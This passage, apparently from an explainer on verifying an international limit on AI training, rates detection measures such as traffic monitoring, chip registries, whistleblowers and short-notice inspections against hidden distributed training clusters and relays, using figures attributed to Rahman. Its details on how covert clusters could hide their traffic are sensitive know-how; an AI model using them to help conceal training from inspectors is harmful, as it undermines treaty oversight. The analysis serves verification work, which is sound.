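| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registering clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

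The poor rating for bandwidth caps applies to small hidden clusters on consumer internet, not to declared sites such as A and B. Slowing the hidden clusters would be extremely burdensome because a government would have to cut everyone's broadband to far below current speeds. The low rating against states matters more for a treaty, since a government could help its own operators hide a cable.

The rating for traffic monitoring also depends on how small the clusters are. In Rahman's scenarios, each cluster needs less than 40 megabits per second, while the average American household can upload at 57 megabits per second. A and B need 8 gigabits per second, which is 140 times the household figure, so their traffic couldn't pass for home internet use, though it could pass for ordinary datacenter traffic.

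Chip registries and memory thresholds would help an inspector find training sites but not relays, because a relay doesn't need any AI chips. Whistleblowers and inspections are more useful for finding relays. Someone has to rent each relay, install its equipment and pay its bills, and Rahman argues that the number of possible informants grows with the number of sites. It would be much harder to keep 159 relays secret than seven.

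The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, which Rahman cites as a precedent for short-notice inspections. Finding even one hidden cluster can expose the rest of an operation. Finding a relay should do the same if the agreement lets inspectors enter the building, because the relay's settings have to include the addresses it forwards data to.
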